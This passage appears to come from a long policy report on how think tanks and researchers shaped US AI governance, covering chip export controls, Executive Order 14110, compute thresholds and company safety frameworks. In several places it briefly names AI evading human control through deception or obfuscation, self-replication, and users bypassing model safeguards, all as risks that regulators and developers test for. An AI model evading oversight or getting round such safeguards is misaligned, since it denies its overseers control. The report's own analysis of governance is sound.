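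The combination of controls on chips and chipmaking equipment also resembles Flynn's reasoning. On 1 September 2022 news emerged that the government had stopped the chip designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that this would hand Chinese chip designers new customers, which was Flynn's worry in 2020. The October rules addressed the objection by restricting chipmaking equipment as well. But *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that industry experts had reached the same conclusion and spent September waiting for a second announcement.

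Allen also explained why officials gave up on civilian sales. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but shell companies bought them instead, and one centre built leading supercomputers with them. Flynn saw the Xeon restrictions as a warning that chip controls push China to make its own chips, while Allen saw them as evidence that controls on military buyers alone do not work. The government acted on Allen's lesson, against at least the published advice of the researchers it had hired.

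### Rival explanations

American officials had learned what cutting off chips could do before anyone from CSET joined the Biden administration. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, and the ban ended that July after the company agreed to a large penalty. In May 2019 the department restricted exports to Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world with American equipment or software.

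Industry observers arguably saw the Huawei measures as the start of the new period, Andreas Schumacher notes in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* Government practice shaped CSET's research. Khan took the idea of presumptive denial from existing practice, and in 2021 he cited a Taiwanese chipmaker's compliance with the Huawei rule as evidence that Washington could control foreign factories on its own. The officials who drafted the October rules could have drawn on the same practice without reading CSET.

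Military concern about China also seems sufficient to explain the rules, without any theory about advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It had been adding Chinese supercomputing organisations to its restricted list since February 2015, under three presidents.

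Senior officials outside the CSET circle held similar views. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on 16 September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, whereas earlier policy had aimed to stay a fixed distance ahead. In a client note, the law firm Covington & Burling treated the speech as a preview of the rules (Covington, 2022). In March 2021, a congressionally created commission on AI and national security, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China. Matheny was a member, so the commission is not a fully independent source of the idea.

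Other think tanks offered related advice. In April 2020, the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Countering China's Technonationalism*, which called on leading democracies to rethink their exports of chip technology. This suggests that the general advice would have reached Washington without CSET, though CNAS, too, was not fully independent of CSET, because they shared a funder.

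### The hiring documents and the money

The funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grant-maker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's budget. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details from government records obtained under the freedom of information law. Matheny had hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profit organisations. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

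Critics see a conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic's $124 million funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were using such appointments to push an anti-competitive agenda from inside the government.

Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and took direction only from the president and his senior staff. He added that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it.

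The documents are not enough to support the criticism. They show who hired Buchanan and that taxpayers covered his pay, but not what he wrote or whom he persuaded. CSET's main recommendations predate the investment in Anthropic, so a wish to help that company cannot explain them. Open Philanthropy did have an earlier tie to the industry through a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, though it describes this as support for safety work. The Examiner's reporter concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, which is a version of the selection explanation.

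### The Horizon fellowships

The same funder supports a second programme that places people directly in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped to create in 2022, selects specialists in AI and biosecurity and pays their salaries while they work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. In Buchanan's case, by contrast, the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary.

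Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy in Congress and federal agencies. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees with much influence over AI rules.

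Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that the network's focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted fuller disclosure of where the fellows came from.

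Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and one of the people Flynn had thanked for comments on his 2020 brief, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or steer fellows to particular offices. His point about screening is in some tension with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. That language later disappeared from Horizon's description of the programme.

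Politico showed that the fellows were well placed, but it did not identify any clause that a fellow wrote or any senator whose position a fellow changed. Heinrich's office said that the senator decided policy himself, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI. An aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mostly on the law subsidising American chip production, and the committee later hired the fellow full time. The hire suggests the fellowships met a real need for technical staff. Supporters and critics both told Politico that Congress had too few such people, which makes it hard to say whether a fellow from another programme, a company's lobbyist or nobody would have done the work otherwise.

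### Influence or selection

An administration that already wanted tighter controls would naturally hire people who had argued for them. If this is what happened, the appointments reflect existing agreement, and the research affected who held the posts but not the policy. Matheny's career fits this explanation well, since his intelligence background and his seat on the AI commission would have made him a candidate even if CSET had never existed.

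Khan is a harder case because his reports were probably a large part of his qualification for the job. Selection and influence can also both occur, as Zaks described for rival explanations. Officials may have chosen Khan because he agreed with them and then relied on his knowledge of which machines China could not replace.

Under CSET's recommendations, American companies could have kept selling AI chips to ordinary Chinese businesses, but the 2022 controls restricted those sales. This difference limits how much of the policy we can credit to CSET's written reports. Khan and Buchanan may have changed their minds after seeing classified evidence, lost the argument, or had no say on civilian sales, and the public record would look the same in each case.

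That record is thin because the Bureau of Industry and Security, citing urgency, put the rules into force at once and invited comments afterwards. It held no public consultation on a draft that an investigator could search for CSET's wording. Better evidence would be White House memoranda from 2021 and 2022 showing who proposed combining the chip and equipment controls, and whether anyone had objected.

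On the available evidence, the United States would probably have tightened chip controls on China without CSET. CSET's former staff may have made the rules more precise or brought them forward by some months. Even this is uncertain, since career officials at the Commerce Department already knew the legal tools from the Huawei case.

The Horizon programme would be easier to test, because an evaluator could compare the bills and questions from offices that took a fellow with those from similar offices that wanted one but did not get one.

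### The controls after 2022

The original chip threshold left a gap that let Nvidia sell Chinese customers slightly slower chips, which the Commerce Department judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The department closed much of the gap in October 2023 and issued further major updates in December 2024 and January 2025, according to CSIS (2025). Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment during 2023, which moved the policy closer to the joint action that Khan had wanted.

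In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world and capped the number that many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework. The Examiner's article says that the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", which a reader could easily take to mean the 2022 controls that Buchanan helped create, but those stayed in force.

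Officials changed how strictly they applied the controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed the move (ITIF (2025)). The administration reversed course that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. The following month the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of about that class.

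The result on paper is closer to Khan's 2021 advice, since some commercial buyers in China can again hope for licences, but the motives differ. Khan wanted to sell chips to China to deprive Chinese factories of customers, while denying those factories equipment and keeping the chips away from the armed forces. A levy on sales does not keep chips from the armed forces unless officials can check who uses them. The difficulty of checking led Washington to stop distinguishing between civilian and military users in 2022.

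### Did the controls make anyone safer?

In 2021, Khan argued on safety grounds that governments should monitor exports of the chips needed to train the most advanced AI systems, and restrict developers who worked so carelessly that rivals might cut corners to keep up. The United States, however, never justified the 2022 controls mainly as protection against AI accidents. By Khan's argument, controls help if they keep powerful systems away from reckless developers and give careful ones more time, but do harm if they convince the American and Chinese governments that they are in a race.

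The rules contain little of the monitoring that Khan described. They work by denying chips to a country regardless of how each developer there behaves, so a cautious Chinese company loses access along with a reckless one.

Supporters of denial point to China's remaining weakness in manufacturing. The conservative think tank American Compass called for banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, arguing that Chinese AI chips lagged by at least a generation and that production was severely constrained (American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*). ITIF disagreed, arguing that the controls had sped up China's efforts to build its own chip industry and deprived American companies of revenue they needed for research.

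Schumacher's study casts doubt on the claim that the controls would harm research. He compared the research spending of 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after each set of controls. Companies affected by the 2022 rules raised spending by 68 per cent, against 27 per cent for the others. Schumacher thinks the AI boom may explain the gap, because the affected companies were the ones selling to data centres. The study therefore shows that the controls did not visibly damage research during a boom, but not that they were harmless. It suggests that Khan's warning of irreparable harm was too strong, at least for the first two years.

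It is less clear whether the controls held back Chinese AI. In March 2025 CSIS judged that China's AI sector remained competitive with America's despite years of restrictions. That could mean that the controls had failed, that Chinese developers were still using chips they had bought earlier, or that China would have been further ahead without the controls. Nobody can observe the last possibility directly. Even a proven delay would not show that the controls improved safety, because that depends on whether American developers used the time to make their systems safer or only more powerful.

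## The 2023 US executive order and the RAND recommendations

Officials issued the chip controls without a public draft, so investigators had little to compare with the advice of CSET's former staff. There is more public evidence about the same administration's main policy on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Six weeks earlier Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had given senators six written recommendations on AI. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Senator Cruz later claimed that the order captured all six recommendations, which can be checked because both texts are public.

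### What companies had to report

The executive order, archived by AGORA as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), covered jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI as well as safety. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

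The reports covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models, trained on broad data and with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A company that was developing such a model, or planned to, had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
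- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which later housed the US AI Safety Institute, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, the use of software tools to influence events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

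Section 4.2 did not require anyone to run a test, fix a problem or delay a release. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a GovAI study, that the reports would still push companies to take precautions, because a company with none to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. This prediction is plausible, but the order was in force too briefly to give anyone much chance to test it.

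The order used compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply, to determine which models it covered. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters that had fast internal connections, stood in one data centre and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

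In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run at the main threshold of 10^26 operations. He assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40 per cent of their top speed of 2,000 trillion operations a second. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes about 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Clark added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to $104 million. By the same method, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million.

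These sums show that the duty could apply to only a few companies. While the interim threshold applied, it exempted every general-purpose developer not prepared to spend about $100 million on one model. Cruz's letter nevertheless said the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, or even considering it.

### RAND's part in the drafting

Alstott had recently left government when he testified to senators on 19 September 2023. He had been an assistant director in the White House science office and a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the same title Khan held. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) was most worried about biology. He said that existing models could already help people plan attacks with pandemic diseases, and that without safeguards a single person would eventually be able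 to start a pandemic.

Accounts differ on how much RAND contributed to the order. Cruz set them out in a letter of 13 September 2024 to Jason Matheny, RAND's president and the founding director of CSET (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4. Matheny had acknowledged, a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson then described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny himself had no role in crafting the order.

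According to all of these accounts, RAND advised the White House on at least some provisions. RAND's admission is good evidence of this because the organisation had a reason to play down its role. Its reputation depends on being non-partisan, and the order was the policy of one party's president. The accounts differ on how much RAND wrote, which the drafts would show. Cruz asked RAND for documents and a detailed explanation by 27 September 2024.

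Cruz is hostile to the order. His letter presents it as an attempt to control speech, an account that is more alarming if the order had a powerful outside author. The letter cites the two texts to support its claim about the six recommendations but does not compare them provision by provision.

The letter also raised the issue of funding. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of CSET and the Horizon fellowships, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. Matheny was on Horizon's board and was one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company. The funding continued after the order was revoked. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records a gift of $2.5 million in May 2025 for Matheny to spend at his discretion, partly on training in technology policy.

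None of this shows who wrote which clause. The grants are relevant to what RAND chose to study, since a funder that worries about catastrophic risk will pay for work on it. They are also relevant to how independent RAND was of other groups urging similar rules, which matters more for judging the order.

### The six recommendations beside the order

The table sets Alstott's proposals against sections 4.1 to 4.4 of the order, which deal with dangerous models, infrastructure and weapons.

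| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Require owners of large clusters to report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Required reports on clusters, and told the Commerce Department to propose reports and identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud services |
| Require developers to protect models trained with more than, say, 10^26 operations | Required developers to report how they protected models above 10^26 operations |
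| Require independent assessments before, during and after training, with unsafe models held back | Required developers to report the results of their own tests |
| Create a "safe harbor" in which companies can share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to check their customers | Set up a framework to encourage checks on customers |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Set up a framework to encourage screening, and made its use a condition of federal research funding |

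Cruz's claim is accurate about the topics of five recommendations but wrong about the safe harbor. The closest provision is a board that was to advise the government and operators of critical infrastructure on AI safety and security, and it offered no protection to companies that admitted problems.

The order was also weaker than Alstott's advice on all five shared topics. He had compared the assessments he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, which can stop a launch. The order gave nobody such power over a model. Instead, it asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to study the misuse of AI for weapons and recommend ways of regulating it. The order also required reports only on larger clusters. Alstott suggested a threshold of more than 10,000 advanced chips, while the order's threshold works out at about 50,000 H100s, using Clark's figure for that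 chip.

Some of the dilution probably has a legal explanation. Congress can create a new licensing power, but a president acting alone has to rely on existing laws. The order's demand for information rested on the Defense Production Act. Its cloud rules rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which concerns foreign threats, and this may be why the identity checks covered only foreigners. No comparable law covered gene synthesis, so the order relied on the government's control of research grants. Legal review could therefore have turned a strong RAND draft into something much like the final text, but officials who had never read RAND's advice would have faced the same limits.

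The order was issued forty-one days after the hearing. Given its length, drafting was probably well advanced by the day of the hearing. If Alstott was already helping with it, his testimony may describe ideas that were in the draft, whether or not they were his. In that case, the testimony would not be the cause of its resemblance to the order.

### How much a resemblance can prove

A worked example shows how much weight a match between two texts can bear. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose we begin 50 per cent confident that RAND supplied the text. Suppose a full match between the recommendations and the order had a probability of 0.8 if RAND did supply it, and 0.3 if RAND and the White House were both drawing on ideas then in circulation. By Bayes' theorem, a full match raises our confidence to

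0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 73 per cent

The 0.3 is the hardest of these numbers to defend, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance of a full match from common ideas alone | Confidence that RAND supplied the text |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 73% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 50% |

The match between RAND's six recommendations and the executive order is strong evidence of RAND's influence if the recommendations were unusual, but no evidence if every informed person in Washington was making them. Using the match as evidence therefore requires studying the other proposals of 2023 as closely as RAND's.

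The match was only partial. With the same invented numbers, the lack of a full match lowers our confidence that RAND wrote the draft to 22 per cent, because a RAND draft would usually have produced one. That figure is too low because it doesn't account for the lawyers. It is fairer to consider the chance of a partial and weakened match. If that chance is 60 per cent with a RAND draft and 50 per cent without one, our confidence rises only from 50 to 55 per cent. RAND's admission is much better evidence that it advised the drafters than any resemblance between the documents.

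These figures concern where the wording of the reporting duty came from. They don't give the probability that RAND caused the duty, because the White House could have decided on it before asking anyone for wording.

We also need to estimate whether a similar duty would have appeared without RAND. Suppose we accept the 73 per cent and also think that, if RAND did supply the text, there was a one in four chance that no similar duty would have appeared without it. The chance that RAND made the difference between a duty and no duty is then about 18 per cent. To improve the one in four estimate, we need to know what else was pushing the White House in the same direction.

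### The company commitments and work inside government

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights and to share information about risks with governments. The dangers they agreed to test for included biological weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication. Three months later, the order required interim results on the same four subjects. The content of the required reports is closer to these commitments than to Alstott's testimony, which does not mention tool use or self-replication.

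The commitments also make it more likely that some reporting duty would have followed without RAND. The companies had already promised officials that they would do the tests, and asking to see the results was a modest next step. However, RAND staff could have advised on the commitments too, so RAND may have influenced the reporting duty even if it came from the commitments and not the testimony.

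Government work on AI risk was under way even earlier. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, was already in charge of the administration's AI strategy in the spring of 2023 and thought the public might not be worried enough. The cloud provisions in Biden's order built on an order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, which President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021. Biden's order also told officials to draw on existing government guidance when they wrote the gene-synthesis framework. Three of Alstott's six recommendations therefore had precedents in official practice.

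Other think tanks were pressing for rules too. Alstott testified alongside Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). Ten days before Biden signed the order, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded groups had recently appeared in the capital, some of them urging limits on the development of advanced models. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some shared a funder, Dustin Moskovitz. The presence of these other groups makes it more likely that the White House would have heard similar advice without RAND. But because the groups overlapped in funding and outlook, they were not fully independent sources of advice.

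### "Frontier AI Regulation"

In July 2023, a group of 24 people from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and several universities and think tanks published the most detailed public proposal of that summer, a white paper on the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described three difficulties for a regulator: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and a model can spread quickly once somebody copies or publishes it.

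They concluded that rules had to apply while a company was still developing a model, and proposed three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what is being built, and ways to enforce the standards. They thought the government might eventually need to license the release of the riskiest models, and perhaps their development. In support, they quoted Matheny, RAND's president, who had told Congress that the country needed a licensing regime that took account of the computing power behind a model. The two accounts of the order's origins are therefore not independent.

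The order included the reporting and the standards but not the licences. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model also resembles the paper's wording. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of sufficiently dangerous abilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out powerful cyber attacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition gives three: helping non-experts with weapons, enabling cyber attacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

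This shared wording is the closest equivalent in this case to the copied misprint in the example of the invented ministry. Two writers could easily both list weapons and hacking, but they would be much less likely to independently write "through means of deception" followed by "obfuscation". Alstott's testimony contains no similar wording. The phrase is strong evidence that somebody who worked on the definition had read either the paper or an earlier text that the paper also drew on. That person may have been a White House official, one of the paper's many contributors or a member of RAND's staff.

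The paper may therefore have influenced the order through RAND, in which case both may deserve credit. It also complicates the "common ideas" in the worked example, because if RAND and the White House were both drawing on ideas from a paper like this one, then research contributed to the order even if RAND's share was small. RAND was replaceable partly because other researchers had done similar work, so the whole field may have had a much larger counterfactual effect than any one institution in it.

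Critics of such proposals worry that large companies will help write rules that keep out small ones. The white paper's contributors included staff of three large developers, and the paper lists regulatory capture and the concentration of power among the dangers of its approach. The objection is stronger against licences than against section 4.2, which required companies to report information and applied only to those that could afford a very expensive model.

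### Where 10^26 came from

The white paper used the figure of 10^26 operations three months before the order did. In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues gave it as an example of a limit below which models could be exempt, and noted that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. They said they had no definite recommendation. They liked a compute threshold because it is simple and objective, a developer can tell before training whether a model will cross it, and anyone who can pay for that much computing can also pay to comply with the rules.

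In September, Alstott used the same number as a possible cut-off for his security requirement, describing it as several times larger than any AI system so far. In October, the order used the number for a different duty. It is unclear who put it there and why.

The shared number is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. People who set compute thresholds tend to choose powers of ten, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler put the most advanced models of the day between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. An official who wanted to cover future models but not existing ones would probably have chosen 10^26 without any advice, since 10^25 would have covered models already on sale and 10^27 would have missed the next generation. The 16 nm limit in the chip controls was likewise an obvious choice given the technology.

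The order's other figures would be better evidence of who wrote its thresholds. Neither Alstott's testimony nor the white paper's appendix on definitions mentions the 10^23 operations for biological models, the 10^20 operations a second for clusters or the connection speed of 100 gigabits a second. The biological figure was also disputable. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold made sense in that field, because data quality matters more there. Specialised biology models also need about a hundred times less computing than general ones, which brings in many small developers. If a dated RAND draft contained these three numbers before any government draft did, it would nearly settle who wrote the thresholds.

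Research probably influenced the choice of training compute as the measure more than it influenced the threshold. Regulators could instead have defined powerful models by their test scores, number of users or company size. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that proposed training compute as the basis for regulation, including *Frontier AI Regulation*. Because so few people had proposed the idea, officials are less likely to have come up with it on their own. But they already used limits on computing performance in export controls, including those of October 2022, and could have adapted them.

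### Repeal, and the thresholds that survived

In April 2024 RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter as a sign of RAND's ambitions. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The reporting duty lasted less than a year, and there is little public evidence of what it produced. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it before the repeal. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 nobody had officially reported a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, though one biological model was estimated to exceed the lower limit for such models. Companies also had to report planned training,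 so some may have filed information that never became public. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether any official learned of a danger from a report or acted on one.

Drafters had deliberately set the threshold above the models of 2023. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest models take some 20 months to grow tenfold. Trump repealed the order after less than 15 months, at about the time when a growing number of models would have begun to cross the threshold, so there was little chance to see the duty work.

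The EU's threshold survived because it was part of a law. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can try to show that its model is safe despite its size. These duties applied only from August 2025, but the threshold, lower than the US one, already covered existing models. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 one model available in the EU had officially passed it, and estimates put several others above it. Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating many more companies than it expected. The Commission can change the number, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave it as 10^25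 in October 2026.

The 10^26 threshold remained in use in the United States after the order was revoked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) described it as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and California's SB 53, signed that September, uses it to define a frontier model. RAND's influence on these later laws is harder to trace than its influence on the order. California's legislators could have taken the number from the order, from the white paper or from each other's bills, and the European threshold is different. The continued use of thresholds supports at most the claim that researchers helped make training compute a normal way to decide which developers to regulate.

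A fixed threshold can also become outdated. Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would do so automatically. Cheaper chips let smaller companies cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to review the American figure at least every couple of months, and the repeal ended any such review. A legislature that copies 10^26 without providing for updates adopts a threshold based on a judgement about the models of 2023.

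In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's administration was close to adopting many Biden-era AI policies and that he was considering an executive order to create a joint government-industry group. Two weeks later he had backed off. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributed the reversal to lobbying by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The administration had campaigned against the 2023 order, so the fact that it nearly issued its own is some evidence that the pressure for oversight did not depend on RAND. Its retreat also suggests that a few people with access to the president can stop an order as easily as others can help write one.

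## Company safety frameworks and the shaping of norms

President Trump could end the reporting duty because it came from his predecessor's order, but he could not end the policies that AI companies had written for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a frontier safety framework linking a model's dangerous abilities to safeguards. A small group of researchers had proposed such policies in 2023, and by the end of 2025 both the European Union and California had written them into their rules for the largest developers.

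### From proposal to law

Research can create a norm in stages. Someone describes a practice, and one organisation adopts it and shows that it is workable. Others follow because they agree with it, want to keep up with a rival or are embarrassed not to have it, until any organisation without the practice has to explain why. A legislature may then make it compulsory. In the terms of *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023), the practice moves from soft law, such as guidelines and voluntary codes, to hard law, such as statutes and treaties.

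The proposal for frontier safety frameworks came from ARC Evals, a non-profit team in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and soon afterwards renamed itself METR. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the team asked each developer to state which abilities its current safeguards could handle, and when it would be too dangerous to go on building or releasing more capable models. A good policy would have five parts:

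- limits, meaning the observations that would show it was unsafe to continue;
- the protections needed to contain the risk;
- an evaluation procedure that would catch early warning signs;
- a response, including readiness to pause if protections fell behind;
- accountability, so that outsiders could check whether the company kept its word.

METR also wrote down what it hoped would happen next, which makes its theory of impact easier to test than most. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and that developers would learn by following them. It also hoped that regulators could eventually borrow the practices and hire the people who had run them.

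| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy takes effect |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its proposal |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
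| 10 July 2025 | Independent experts publish the EU's Code of Practice |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |

The Seoul commitments took the practice beyond a few American and British laboratories. The signatories, who included Amazon, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also agreed to define which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary from early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore had nothing comparable a year after the deadline. The norm exists among the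 leading American developers but is much weaker elsewhere.

The EU's code of practice made writing a safety framework a way to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, define risk levels for its most powerful models and plan safeguards for each level. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties under the Act.

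California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that pass 10^26 operations of training compute and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so a developer can comply by writing a modest framework and following it.

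### How a framework works

Anthropic's policy on biological weapons has three parts: a capability threshold, tests and required safeguards. One threshold addresses the concern that a model could help people with modest resources and skill make known chemical or biological weapons. A separate threshold, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, covers novel weapons. Staff test new models against the first threshold with dangerous-capability evaluations, which range from quick checks of biological knowledge to long laboratory trials.

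If a model reaches the threshold, or Anthropic cannot rule out that it has, the company applies safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others stop users from getting dangerous help. Anthropic (2026) describes 2024 plans for the second kind on its policy page. Separate AI models called classifiers would check what the user asks and what the main model writes, updating their score as the text appears so they could act before the answer is complete. Slower systems would then search finished conversations for anything the classifiers missed, and staff would fix the gaps that let users bypass the safeguards.

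### Who drafted what

Anthropic's announcement of its first policy credited ARC Evals, as METR was then called, with originating the approach that inspired the policy, and thanked the team for help with tests of autonomous abilities. This suggests that METR did not copy Anthropic, even though the policy took effect a week before METR published its proposal. The credit is stronger evidence than ordinary thanks because Anthropic benefits from its reputation as the company that went first. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties and attributed much of the design to Paul Christiano, the founder of its parent organisation. The claim that the researchers worked with the first adopter passes a hoop test and comes close to passing a smoking-gun test.

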